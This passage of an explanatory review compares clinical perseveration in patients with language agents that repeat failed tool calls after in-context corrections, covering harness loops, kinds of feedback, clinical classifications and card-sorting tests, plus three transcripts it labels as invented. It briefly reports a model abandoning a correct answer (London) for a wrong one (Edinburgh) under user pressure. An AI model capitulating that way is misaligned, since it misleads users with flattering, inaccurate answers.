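# Perseveration in language agents and why in-context correction often fails to redirect them

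## Perseveration and the way a correction reaches a language agent

Perseveration is the clinical term for repeating a response that no longer fits the situation, or keeping to a rule despite new evidence against it. It is common after brain injury. For example, a patient who has just named a cup may call the next few objects cups too. Language agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a calendar or editing a file. They can behave similarly, sometimes repeating an action after receiving a message that it failed.

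Suppose a user asks a scheduling agent what is on the calendar for 19 September 2026. The agent calls the calendar tool with `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`. The tool accepts only dates in the form 2026-09-19, so it returns a format error. The agent writes an apology and a promise to fix the date, then sends the same call again.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used this same pair of dates, the one a person would write and the one the tool needs, in a simulated office where small language models worked with twelve tools. The mistake is an ordinary one. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, lists a wrongly formatted date among the errors that a tool should return so that the model can correct itself and retry.

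### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls and controls what the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the scheduling agent works the same way. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. At the start, this consists of standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model then writes either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it and appends both the call and its result to the context. The harness then sends the whole context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call.

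Gumaan writes one turn of this cycle as

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the observation (whatever the tool returned), and $\oplus$ means joining the new pair to the end. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This is deliberate, because the provider can then reuse the computation already done for the shared part.

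When the scheduling agent makes its second attempt, its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how input becomes output, are the same as in the first. Only the end of the context has changed, where the failed call now appears word for word, followed by the error message. The record is the part of the context that shows what the agent has done and what resulted. An in-context correction is feedback from a tool or a person that is added to the context as text and does not change the weights.

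A language agent has no separate channel for learning that it made an error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied how a harness reports failed tool calls, and they observe that the failure reaches the model "only as text inside that history". The error message appears alongside the instructions, the tool descriptions, the date as the user typed it and the failed call, all of which influence what the model writes next. In Gumaan's simulated office, the required date format was already in the context twice before the first attempt, once among the general rules and once in the description of the calendar tool. Codex does attach roles to messages to mark how much weight the model should give them (system first, then developer, user and assistant), but in Bolin's example the output of a tool has no role.

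Corrections still often work. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revised answers that models wrote with and without the user's feedback. On naturalistic cases, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more but still failed on nearly half the cases.

The apology in the scheduling example is also just output text, and it doesn't commit the model to anything. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges to 14 models and found an explicit apology in 33% of the replies. Of those, 59% kept the original claim. Keeping it was often sensible, since about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct and the scripts challenged right and wrong answers alike. But replies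 without an apology kept the claim 68% of the time, so an apology is very weak evidence that anything has changed. People still seem to respond to apologies. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the chatbot's apologies were the strongest positive predictor that a student would stay engaged.

### Three conditions

A repeated action counts as perseveration only if the context already contained evidence against it and the agent could have responded differently. The repetition may come immediately or some steps later. The scheduling agent meets these conditions because it makes the same call again with the error message in its context, when it could have entered a valid date.

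"Another response" includes stopping. If the agent lacks permission to access the calendar, rewording the call will not help, but the agent can still stop and tell the user why.

Whether a response counts as a repeat depends on how responses are compared. Gumaan counted repeats both byte for byte and after putting the arguments into a standard order, so that a call with reordered arguments still counted. If the scheduling agent's second try were "19 September 2026", it would count as a new action under either method, even though the agent would still be following the rule that failed, which was to write dates the way people write them.

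Several things look like perseveration but lack one of its conditions. The simplest is sensible persistence. Suppose the calendar server is briefly overloaded and returns a temporary failure. The message is no evidence that the call was wrong, so the agent should send the call again, provided that a repeat does no harm (a second attempt at a payment might charge the customer twice). Woo and colleagues therefore sort errors by the right response: repeating the same call for a transient error, changing the call for a fixable one, and stopping and reporting for an unrecoverable one. Models also mishandle transient errors. When the error stayed in the ordinary tool message, five of the six open models in their first study repeated the call in at most 37% of the cases where repeating was correct. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) includes both faults in its taxonomy of agent errors, the "doom loop" of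 repeated steps and the failure to retry a step when needed.

A correction can also fail because it never reaches the model. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a Model Context Protocol proposal that has since become final, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. Under the older rules, the client software could catch the rejection without passing it to the model. According to the proposal, the coding tool Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and repeat the identical request three times. Someone who saw only the calls would think the model had the same fault as the scheduling agent. But the model never received the correction, so the fix is to forward the error message to it.

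A correction can also be lost after it reaches the agent. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. Codex stays within this limit through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length. Suppose the user told the scheduling agent early on to always put the year first, and the condensed version omits that instruction. If the old format returns two hundred steps later, the agent has lost the instruction rather than persisted despite it. An overseer may be unable to tell which happened, because the condensed history in Codex includes an encrypted item that people cannot read. Other corrections are designed to last a single step. Woo and colleagues built a layer that adds guidance only to the request immediately after a failure.

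Automatic loop detectors mostly check whether the old response has returned, and ignore the other conditions for perseveration. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) flags an agent that sends the same call with the same arguments in three consecutive steps, or that repeats a cycle of actions. Another of its flags, "failure inertia", is closer to perseveration. It applies when the agent gets the same type of error again without having taken an effective recovery step. Even this flag comes with advice to the model to work out whether the error is a real failure or an expected outcome, which seems right because counting repeats can't distinguish the two.

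### Kinds of correction

Corrections differ in how much they leave the model to work out. The scheduling agent could receive any of these:

| Kind | Text in the context | Left for the model to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare error signal | "Error: request failed." | What was wrong and what would be right |
| Diagnosis | "The date argument has the wrong format." | The right format |
| Named alternative | "Use date='2026-09-19'." | Almost nothing |
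| Prohibition | "Do not send that call again." | Which other call to make |
| Order to stop | "Make no more calls. Tell the user what happened." | How to report the failure |

Real messages mix them. The booking tool in the Model Context Protocol proposal answers a malformed date with "date must be in dd/mm/yyyy format", which is a diagnosis and comes close to naming the alternative. (It is also the wrong format for the calendar tool, so an agent that uses both has two conflicting rules about dates in its context.)

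These kinds of correction do not work equally well. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. In one condition, the feedback after a wrong answer was only "The answer is wrong!" In another, a second model that had the correct answer, and the worked solution where one existed, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Llama-4-Maverick finished 26.7 percentage points higher with the explanations than without them on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 10.6 points higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Every model still levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may level off at a different accuracy.

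Telling an agent which actions would be valid can help more than telling it what went wrong. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested agents on text-based games, where the program checking each move can list the moves that would have been legal. Feedback that gave the location of the failure, the offending value and the admissible alternatives raised the number of games won from 14 to 36 out of 50 for a Qwen model and from 8 to 29 for a Llama model. Without the alternatives, results stayed close to those for the raw error message. Presenting the same information in plain prose instead of labelled fields made almost no difference, so the gain came from the content. A calendar tool could easily supply the correct date format because that format is already defined, but a mathematics tutor could not supply the correct alternative without giving away the answer.

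Early evidence on prohibitions is discouraging. Gumaan found that neither an instruction not to repeat failed calls nor a longer, more helpful error message changed the probability of repeating them much. His models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He also measured the probability of repeating one particular string, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured correct answers, so both findings can be true.

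Woo and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B would stop calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. When the harness deleted the failed exchange and added its note to the end of the user's original request, the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases, even though the note said "Do not call any tool again". When the harness kept the failed exchange and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Stronger wording had not helped, but changing the message's position and what came before it did. The failure was specific to the Llama models in the study, so the result shows that the way a correction is delivered can determine whether a model follows it, but not how often this happens.

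### Giving way to a wrong correction

An agent should not adopt every correction, even though doing so would prevent perseveration, because some corrections are wrong. Alnasser and colleagues illustrate this opposite failure with a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK. When the user replies that this is completely false, the model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh. The scheduling agent could make the same mistake. If it had sent 2026-09-19 and a user wrongly told it to put the day first, it should keep the date as it was and explain why.

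This is why the first condition refers to evidence. A format error from the tool that will process the date is strong evidence about the date. A user's flat contradiction is weaker evidence. Some objections hardly bear on the claim, such as disputes over the model's competence or its right to give advice, which are among the six kinds of challenge that Alnasser and colleagues distinguish. A test that counted only how often a model changes its answer would score the Edinburgh reply as a success.

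### What the clinical comparison can offer

Some of the methods clinicians use to study perseveration also apply to language agents. In card-sorting tasks, for example, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it. Clinicians score a return to the old rule separately from other mistakes. If the scheduling agent's second attempt were 2026-19-09, with day and month swapped, that would be an error but not perseveration. Clinicians also classify cases by whether a rule, an earlier answer or the current action persists.

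The most useful thing to borrow from research on patients may be its rival hypotheses. A patient who repeats an answer may have missed the feedback, taken it in but been unable to suppress the old response, or failed to find a new one. Each possibility has a rough counterpart in the scheduling agent, and each would need a different remedy. Jiang and colleagues took a similar approach to why their models resisted feedback. They tested whether the models' confidence, the complexity of the reasoning or the familiarity of the material explained the resistance, and none did.

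The comparison with patients does not show that the two kinds of perseveration share a cause. In patients, perseveration usually follows damage or disease, often in the frontal lobes. A language model has no frontal lobes, and the scheduling agent repeats itself without any damage to its weights. Two systems can produce the same behaviour for unrelated reasons. Woo and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own result, noting that the effect of the new user message supports an explanation based on how the conversation is built but does not establish an internal cognitive mechanism.

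Woo and colleagues could remove a failed trial from a model's context and rerun the session from the same point, which a clinician cannot do with a patient's memory. They changed only how the failure appeared in the context, and their software reproduced every token when they reran an unchanged conversation.

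## Types of perseveration in patients and their counterparts in agents

Clinicians classify perseveration mainly by what persists, which can be a movement, an answer or an approach to a task. They have proposed several classifications since the 1890s, and the categories overlap.

### From Neisser to Sandson and Albert

The German psychiatrist Clemens Neisser introduced the term "perseveration" in 1895 (some writers give 1894). According to *Perseveration* (Lamar and Libon, 2018), early accounts assumed that one unidentified deficit underlay disorders as different as psychosis and aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

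Ten years later the neurologist Hugo Liepmann distinguished three types. In intentional perseveration, a patient responds to a new request with an earlier response. In tonic perseveration, the patient cannot end an action, and may, for example, be unable to let go of someone's hand after shaking it. In clonic perseveration, the patient keeps repeating an action, such as drawing loop after loop when the examiner wanted one. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri (2022) still use Liepmann's types in *We Move or Are We Moved?*, but note that researchers have never agreed on a classification. The label "intentional" is unfortunate because most theorists count a repeated response as perseveration only if the patient did not mean to repeat it, as Wu, White and colleagues (2018) note in *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

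The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria classified perseveration differently. *Two Kinds of Motor Perseveration in Massive Injury of the Frontal Lobes* (Luria, 1965) describes two women with large frontal tumours. One, a 42-year-old factory worker, could move from task to task but could not stop a movement once she had started it. When asked to draw a single circle, she went round and round. When asked for a cross and a circle, she drew both, each with many extra strokes. The extra strokes almost disappeared when she drew a house. Luria concluded that her plan of action was intact and that she repeated only the movements that carried it out.

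The other woman, aged 56, could stop a movement but not change the plan. She drew a square correctly, then kept drawing squares when the examiner asked for a circle or a cross. Later she wrote a row of g's instead of her name, and wrote them again when she was supposed to copy a triangle. She said "Not that", tried once more, and wrote another row of letters. Neither guiding her hand around the triangle nor a thirty-minute break helped.

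In 1984 Sandson and Albert proposed the three types that later research on patients often uses. In continuous perseveration, the patient prolongs or repeats the current action without stopping. In recurrent perseveration, the patient repeats an earlier response to a later, different prompt. In stuck-in-set perseveration, the patient keeps to a rule, category or strategy that no longer applies. This scheme separates errors that Luria grouped together. Ewing (1985), in *The Neurocognitive Mechanisms Underlying Perseveration*, points out that Luria's category covers both repeated content and a repeated mode of activity. The 56-year-old's squares are recurrent errors, but writing letters when the task was to draw looks more like stuck-in-set perseveration, because she kept to an activity.

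The schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Behaviour | Liepmann | Luria | Sandson and Albert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing loop after loop | Clonic | Repetition of a movement | Continuous |
| Failing to release a grip | Tonic | No separate type | Continuous |
| Giving an old answer to a new request | Intentional | Inertia of the plan of action | Recurrent |
| Keeping to an old rule or activity | No separate type | Inertia of the plan of action | Stuck-in-set |

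Perseverations also differ in timing. Ewing writes the patterns as requests and responses. If a patient responds to request A with A, A, A, A, the perseveration is continuous. If the patient responds to A with A and then to B with A, the old response has carried over immediately. The old response can also return after a gap, as when the patient responds to A with A, to B with B, and to C with A. A correct answer therefore does not show that the old response won't return later.

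Classifications also differ in how finely they divide the errors. Goldberg and Tucker, whose 1979 work Ewing describes, ranked patients' drawing errors in a hierarchy. In descending order, a patient might repeat an activity, such as writing when the task was to draw; a feature, such as drawing a cross as a closed outline after several closed shapes; or all or part of the previous figure. When a patient made errors at several levels, the higher-level ones took longer to clear up.

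### Which patients show which type

Sandson and Albert linked recurrent perseveration to damage at the back of the left hemisphere. Niki, Maruyama and colleagues (2014) report in *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* that patients with aphasia produce more of it than healthy people or patients with right-hemisphere damage. In *Perseveration as a Sign of Diffuse and Focal Brain Damage*, Allison (1966) describes a patient who had just named a fountain pen. When shown a watch, the patient merged the old word with the new object, answering "A pen . . . no . . . your pen for telling the time." Sixteen of Allison's 24 patients with language disturbances perseverated, but none did so on every test, and in all but five the perseveration was confined to activities that relied on speech and language.

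These patients are often trying to give the right answer. *Perseveration happens!* (2007) describes people with fluent aphasia who consciously intend to say the correct word but unexpectedly repeat an earlier one.

Stuck-in-set perseveration is associated with frontal damage and is also frequent in Parkinson's disease. Luria's patient who went on writing letters, for example, had frontal damage. Allison saw something similar in two of his patients with language disturbances, who could print the alphabet or write it in script but could not switch between the two on request.

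The evidence on continuous perseveration is less consistent. Sandson and Albert first found it mostly in patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement. This fits the woman who could not stop at one circle, whose tumour reached these structures. Their later work linked it to right-hemisphere damage. Niki and colleagues studied 15 patients after surgery for tumours around the right insula, a region of cortex folded into the side of the brain. Eight drew people with too many fingers and were surprised when the examiner pointed out the hands. This could be continuous perseveration, but the patients rarely repeated themselves on other tasks, so Niki and colleagues suspect a narrower problem with attention to the body.

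Other findings weaken the link between type and lesion. Shindler et al. (1984), in *Intrusions and Perseverations*, found perseveration without frontal dysfunction in patients with Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but comprehension is poor. Ewing compared 18 patients with damage outside the frontal lobes to seven with frontal damage and found similar errors in both groups. *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks* still describes systematic research on the brain mechanisms as scarce. The types are best read as descriptions of behaviour that offer some clues to the site of damage.

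### Tics, stereotypies and habits

Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri distinguish perseveration from other repetitive movement disorders partly by what triggers each one. Most people with tics feel an urge beforehand and can hold the tic back, at least for a while. A stereotypy, such as body rocking, has no goal and usually stops when something distracts the person. Clonic perseveration starts with an outside cue, such as a request to draw a loop or an examiner moving the patient's arm, and continues after the cue ends.

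*Perseveration and Other Repetitive Verbal Behaviors* (Christman, Boutsen and Buckingham, 2004) distinguishes perseveration from similar speech behaviors such as echolalia, in which a person repeats someone else's words. When the scheduling agent from the previous section first sends "September 19, 2026", it is reusing the user's wording. On its second attempt, it could be copying the user again, as in echolalia, or its own failed call, as in perseveration.

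Awareness is a less dependable criterion. *Psychiatric symptoms of Huntington's disease* reports that patients with the disease who perseverate are unaware of the problem and usually untroubled by it, and that this is the best way to tell perseveration from compulsion. But Luria's patient said "Not that", and one of Allison's patients laughed and shook her head when "Wednesday" came out in a list of months.

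Habits are harder to separate from perseveration. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* describes both as not goal-directed, but describes habits as more intentional and more dependent on the situation, past reward and time. It also distinguishes repeating the last action from repeating a policy. Someone who always alternates left and right never repeats the last action, but may be as inflexible as someone who always goes left.

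Consistency can also be harmless. Wu and colleagues gave 33 autistic adults and 47 others repeated choices between a gamble and a sure outcome, such as a 20% chance of £5 against a certain £1. The autistic group took no more risks overall but chose more consistently, and more of them picked the same option every time. Wu and colleagues doubted that this was perseveration, because the choices broke no rule and were not necessarily harmful.

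### Counterparts in agents

The Sandson-Albert types are useful names for what agents do if they refer only to behaviour. In agents, stuck-in-set perseveration means sticking with a failed strategy or tool while changing the details. The scheduling agent would show it by trying one written-out date after another. The comparison is loose because clinicians usually test for this type with a rule that worked until they changed it, as in card sorting, whereas the agent's rule never worked. A closer match would be an agent that kept entering written-out dates after an update made its calendar tool reject them.

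The counterpart of recurrent perseveration is an agent repeating an earlier answer in response to a later question. For example, the agent might give the time of Monday's meeting when the user asks about Thursday's. This resembles the pen and watch example, but the patient's earlier word was only in memory, whereas the agent's earlier answer is still in the context and the model processes it again at every step. There is also no good way to apply the clinical requirement that the repeat be unintended, because an agent's explanation of its answer is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

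Some cases could fit more than one type. One of Allison's patients had to find three hidden objects and kept going back to the place where she had found the first. A coding agent would be doing much the same if it kept reopening the file where it found one bug while looking for a second bug that was in another file. An observer could classify either behavior as an old answer to a new question or as an old search strategy.

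Continuous perseveration corresponds to runaway output. The nearest equivalent of the woman drawing circles is a model that writes the summary a user requested, then repeats the same paragraph until it hits a length limit. There may be no error message, so the evidence that the model should stop is that the user asked for one summary.

Repeated tool calls fit continuous perseveration less well. Ewing quotes a definition by Helmick and Berg that excludes any intervening event, but an agent receives a tool result between one call and the next. The "doom loop" in APEX-Accounting's taxonomy is therefore continuous only in the sense that the agent does not stop. If every result contains the same error message, the agent has repeatedly failed to use the feedback, which is closer to stuck-in-set perseveration.

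### Classifying a repeated error

Five questions help an overseer to classify a repeated agent error:

1. Was the feedback in the context? The overseer should check the exact text that the harness sent before the repeat. If the feedback was missing, the problem is delivery.

2. Was an alternative possible? Stopping and reporting the problem counts as one. If the failure was temporary and a retry was the right response, the repeat was sensible.

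3. Had the agent settled on the old response? Ten successful uses of a tool, or a stated plan, suggest that it had. A single earlier guess is weaker evidence. Occasional repeats also occur without any disorder: Ramage, Bayles and colleagues (1999) found that 4% of healthy people's responses across four tests were perseverative.

4. Is the repeat exact, a paraphrase or the same plan? This resembles Goldberg and Tucker's levels. Software can compare two strings easily, but someone usually has to read the record to recognise the same plan in a new form.

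5. Would a fresh run make the same error? The overseer starts a new context with the same task and leaves out the failed attempt, but includes the information that the feedback supplied. Without that information, the agent might fail simply because nobody had told it the right format.

The type of perseveration depends on both what is repeated and when. Giving an old answer to a new question is recurrent, keeping an old plan or rule after being corrected is stuck-in-set, and continuing an action without a new prompt is continuous.

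The fresh run separates carrying an error over from deriving it anew. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, one run on each side is not enough. Let $p_h$ be the share of runs with the error when the original history is in the context, and $p_f$ the share in fresh runs that contain only the task and the corrective information. Then

$$\Delta = p_h - p_f$$

estimates how much the history adds. If $p_f$ is near zero and $p_h$ is high, the agent is carrying the error over. If both are high and about equal, the agent is probably deriving it anew from the task and its weights. Many cases will be mixed. The estimate is also rough, because removing the history shortens the context and moves the corrective information, and Woo and colleagues found that the position of a message can matter a great deal.

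This result affects the choice of remedy, but not whether the repeat counts as perseveration, which depends on behaviour and evidence. Restarting the agent may remove an error it carried over, but is unlikely to remove one it keeps deriving.

### Three invented transcripts

The following transcripts are invented, and so are the run counts.

In the first invented transcript, an office agent has found four colleagues' phone numbers with `search_directory`. The user now wants Maria Okafor's number. The agent searches for "Maria Okafor" and receives the message "No match. Current staff only. For former staff, use search_archive." It searches the same directory for "M. Okafor" and then for "Okafor".

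The feedback in the agent's context included an alternative. Trying one other spelling was reasonable, since a current colleague might be listed under an initial, but the third search was less so. After four successful searches, the agent had probably settled on the directory. It changed the search string but kept the same plan, so this is stuck-in-set perseveration. The agent keeps to the directory in 15 of 20 runs with the original history, but in only 1 of 20 fresh runs that include the notice about former staff. This difference of 0.70 suggests carry-over. Another set of runs could remove only the failed search and keep the four successful ones, to test which part of the history is responsible.

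In the second invented transcript, an agent answers questions about a lease in its context. It gives the tenant's notice period as 60 days. The user points out that clause 9 sets 90 days, and the agent accepts this. It then gives the rent and the start date correctly. When the user asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit, the agent answers 60 days, although the lease allows only 14 days.

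The user's correction was about the notice period, but the deposit clause was also in the context and showed that the last answer was wrong, so the agent could have given the right figure. It had answered 60 only once before, so there is little sign that it had settled on that number. Still, it repeated the number exactly in response to a new question, with two correct answers in between, which matches the delayed form of recurrent perseveration. The agent answers 60 in 6 of 20 runs with the original conversation and in none of 20 with only the lease and the deposit question. The history therefore appears to contribute to the error, though the agent usually avoids it.

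In the third invented transcript, a coding agent writes `client.fetch_all()` and gets the error "fetch_all was removed in version 4. Use fetch_pages." The agent replies that it will update the code, then writes the same line again.

The correction was in the context and supplied the replacement. The agent had used the old name only once in the session, but it repeated the name exactly. Judged by behaviour, this is stuck-in-set perseveration, because the agent keeps to a convention that no longer applies. The agent is probably producing the old name afresh, although this looks like the clearest case of copying among the three transcripts. It makes the error in 17 of 20 runs with the original history and in 16 of 20 fresh runs that include the notice about version 4, a difference that could easily be chance. One possible reason for the error is that the agent's training text contained many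 programs written for earlier versions. Deleting the failed attempt would therefore do little here, but the harness could reject the old function name before the code runs.

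## Clinical tests, explanations and treatments

The three types of perseveration describe what persists but don't explain why. Researchers look for causes with tests in which a correct response becomes wrong, and they record how long a person or animal takes to stop making it.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

David Grant and Esta Berg of the University of Wisconsin published the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in 1948. Harry Harlow's work with monkeys at the same university inspired the test, according to Kolb's *Brenda Milner* (2022).

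The examiner lays out four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant places cards from a deck of 128 under the key cards, one at a time. The correct match depends on colour, shape or number, but the examiner says only whether each placement is correct. Ten correct placements in a row complete a category, and the examiner then changes the rule without warning. The test ends after six categories or when the deck runs out.

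Suppose a participant has just completed the colour category and the rule is now shape. The next five cards might go like this:

| Card | Placed under | Matches on | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red crosses | One red triangle | Colour | Incorrect | Error by the old rule, before any sign of a change |
| Three blue stars | Four blue circles | Colour | Incorrect | Perseverative error |
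| Four yellow triangles | Four blue circles | Number | Incorrect | Other error |
| One green cross | Three yellow crosses | Shape | Correct | Correct |
| Two blue circles | Four blue circles | Colour and shape | Correct | Correct but ambiguous |

Another score, failure to maintain set, counts how often a participant finds the right rule and then drops it. Someone who sorts by shape five times in a row and then by number, although shape is still correct, has failed to maintain set. Standard scoring requires five correct cards in a row before the error. *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage* (Stuss, Levine and colleagues, 2000) required only three.

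Researchers also disagree about the first card in the table. Stuss and colleagues counted any error that matched the previous rule as perseverative, including this one. *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents' Executive Function* counted it as non-perseverative, because the participant learns only from that error that the rule has changed. The second approach better fits the idea of perseveration as persistence against evidence. Stuss and colleagues also separately counted exact repeats of a response that the examiner had just called wrong, as on the second card. They considered these repeats a better sign of frontal damage, and very few patients with damage elsewhere made them.

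The standard manual has more complicated rules. The scorer compares each response with a "perseverated-to principle", which can change partway through the test. *An improved diagrammatic procedure for interpreting and scoring the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Howlett and Moseley, 2024) corrects the common misunderstanding that perseverative responses are simply those that follow the previous rule. If the participant in the table made three clear errors in a row by sorting on number, number would become the new principle, even though it had not been correct. An ambiguous response, like the last one in the table, counts as perseverative only if it matches the current principle and falls between two clear perseverative errors, so a perseverative response can be correct.

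This rule matters for severely affected patients, who may keep following a rule that never worked. In the study by Stuss and colleagues, nine of the 35 frontal patients did not complete even the first category.

### What a poor score means

Brenda Milner, a neuropsychologist in Montreal, gave the test to patients before and after they had brain surgery, mainly for epilepsy. Patients who lost tissue from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobes, completed an average of 3.3 categories before surgery and 1.4 afterwards, in the figures Kolb reproduces. Patients who lost tissue towards the back of the brain averaged 4.5 before and 4.6 afterwards.

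In Milner's 1963 report, the dorsolateral patients made more perseverative errors than the other groups but a similar number of nonperseverative errors. Milner therefore attributed their low scores to perseveration rather than distraction, as Nyhus and Barceló (2009) explain in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions*.

Later work complicated both parts of this conclusion. Some of the "other" errors are unavoidable, because once colour stops working, even a perfect player has to guess between shape and number and will sometimes guess wrong. *Age effects on EEG correlates of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* calls such errors "efficient" and separates them from errors of distraction. Barceló and Knight (2002) made a similar division in *Both Random and Perseverative Errors Underlie WCST Deficits in Prefrontal Patients* and found that prefrontal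 patients made more random errors as well as more perseverative ones.

An inability to let go of the old rule does not explain random errors, such as those of a patient who leaves colour, tries number, hears "incorrect" and then loses track of which rules are left. Stuss and colleagues found no general increase in non-perseverative errors among their frontal patients, but they did not separate sensible guesses from random choices, so a change in one could have hidden a change in the other.

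The link with the frontal lobes is also weaker than Milner's results suggested. Nyhus and Barceló describe a 1993 study in which patients with hippocampal damage made more perseverative errors than frontal patients, and a 1991 study in which the test classified only 62% of patients correctly. However, a meta-analysis of 42 studies found more perseverative errors after frontal damage. The average difference therefore seems real, but a single patient's score is a poor guide to where the damage is.

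The test may combine two of the clinical types of perseveration. In a brain-imaging study of 72 patients that Nyhus and Barceló summarise, patients who made more stuck-in-set errors had less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, and those who made more recurrent errors had less in the left parietal lobe.

### Reversal learning

Reversal learning is a simpler test that also works with animals. A rat might learn that a striped panel brings food and a dotted one does not. Once it reliably chooses the striped panel, the experimenter switches the food to the dotted one. Monkeys, dogs and cats with frontal damage consistently did badly on such tasks, which is partly why Milner looked for a human equivalent.

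In card sorting, the participant has to switch attention from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape. In a reversal, the relevant feature stays the same, but the value that was correct becomes wrong and vice versa. One ability can change without the other. In *Contrasting mechanisms of impaired attentional set-shifting in patients with frontal lobe damage*, Owen, Roberts and colleagues (1993) describe experiments on marmosets in which loss of the chemical messenger acetylcholine from the prefrontal cortex impaired reversals but not shifts between features. Loss of dopamine from the same region improved shifts between features and had no effect on reversals.

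A rat may fail a reversal test for either of two reasons. It may keep approaching the striped panel because that panel used to bring food, which is perseveration in the usual sense, or it may keep avoiding the dotted panel because that panel used to bring none. Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015), in *The rat's not for turning*, call the second learned non-reward. The ordinary test cannot distinguish the two, because choosing the striped panel and avoiding the dotted one are the same act.

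Many researchers try to separate the two by timing, treating early errors as perseveration and late errors as difficulty in learning the new rule. Nilsson and colleagues object that both panels are present on every trial, so either old association can influence choices at any stage.

Replacing one of the panels works better. If the experimenter swaps the dotted panel for a new one that brings food, the rat has no history of avoiding it, so continued choices of the striped panel suggest perseveration. If the experimenter replaces the striped panel with a new, unrewarded one, the rat cannot return to its old choice, so any extra difficulty suggests learned non-reward. Results vary between species and procedures, but in many of these experiments the history of non-reward had the larger effect.

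### Knowing the rule and not using it

Both tests require participants to discover that something has changed, so a participant may fail just because they have not worked out the new rule. Researchers can check this by telling participants the rule, and many still fail.

The clearest example comes from a card sort used with young children by Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) in *An Age-Related Dissociation between Knowing Rules and Using Them*. In a typical version, a child sorts cards showing red rabbits and blue boats into two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. In the colour game, red rabbits go in the tray with the red boat. The experimenter then announces the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat.

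Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour. If the experimenter asks where the rabbits go in the shape game, they point to the correct tray, but then put the next red rabbit in the wrong one. Most children can switch by about five. Zelazo and colleagues found that three-year-olds could get stuck after sorting only one card by the first rule, so the behaviour does not depend on long practice.

Adults with frontal damage can show a similar gap. Stuss and colleagues gave the card-sorting test three times in one session to 35 patients with frontal damage and 11 with damage elsewhere. The first round used 128 cards and the usual instructions. Before the second, which used 64 cards, the examiner told the patients that the three possible rules were colour, shape and number. In the third, also with 64 cards, the examiner named the first rule and warned the patients each time the rule changed, without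 saying what the new one was. Sixteen healthy people took the first two rounds.

Many patients had already named the three rules unprompted during the test. Hearing the rules from the examiner did not bring the affected frontal groups close to normal performance, and Stuss and colleagues concluded that these patients had trouble using knowledge rather than acquiring it. The warnings helped more. Three of the four frontal groups had done badly from the start. With warnings, these groups completed more than twice as many categories as in the second round and made fewer perseverative errors, but they still did worse than the other patients on several measures.

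The three rounds always came in the same order, so some of this improvement could have come from practice. The warnings also removed part of the task. Normally, a participant who is told "incorrect" has to work out whether the rule has changed or they just made a mistake on the last card.

The fourth frontal group, with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, did about as well as healthy people on the first round. After hearing the three rules, these patients lost a correct rule more often, an average of 2.6 times in 64 cards compared with 1.7 times in 128 before, but they did not perseverate more. Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the patients reflect on something they had been doing automatically, though the experiment did not test this directly. The patients almost stopped losing the correct rule once the examiner also announced each change.

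### Rival explanations

Five explanations have been especially influential. They overlap, and some may apply to different patients.

#### Failed inhibition and learned irrelevance

The traditional explanation of perseveration is that patients cannot suppress an established response. But a patient might drop the old rule easily and still fail because they have learned to ignore the feature that now matters, which psychologists call learned irrelevance. This resembles learned non-reward, except that the ignored feature had no consistent relation to reward, whereas the unrewarded panel in a reversal task reliably meant no food.

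Owen and colleagues designed a computer task to separate the two explanations. Participants chose between two patterns and learned from a word and a tone whether they were right. In one condition, they might learn to choose by shape and ignore some lines. The task then replaced the lines with a new feature, whether the shapes were filled in, which now determined the correct choice. Shape was still visible but no longer useful. Because participants had never learned to ignore the new feature, those who failed were probably still following shape.

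In the other condition, participants learned, for example, to choose by colour and ignore number. Colour was then removed, and participants had to choose by number and ignore a new feature, size. Because they could no longer choose by colour, failure suggested that they were still ignoring number.

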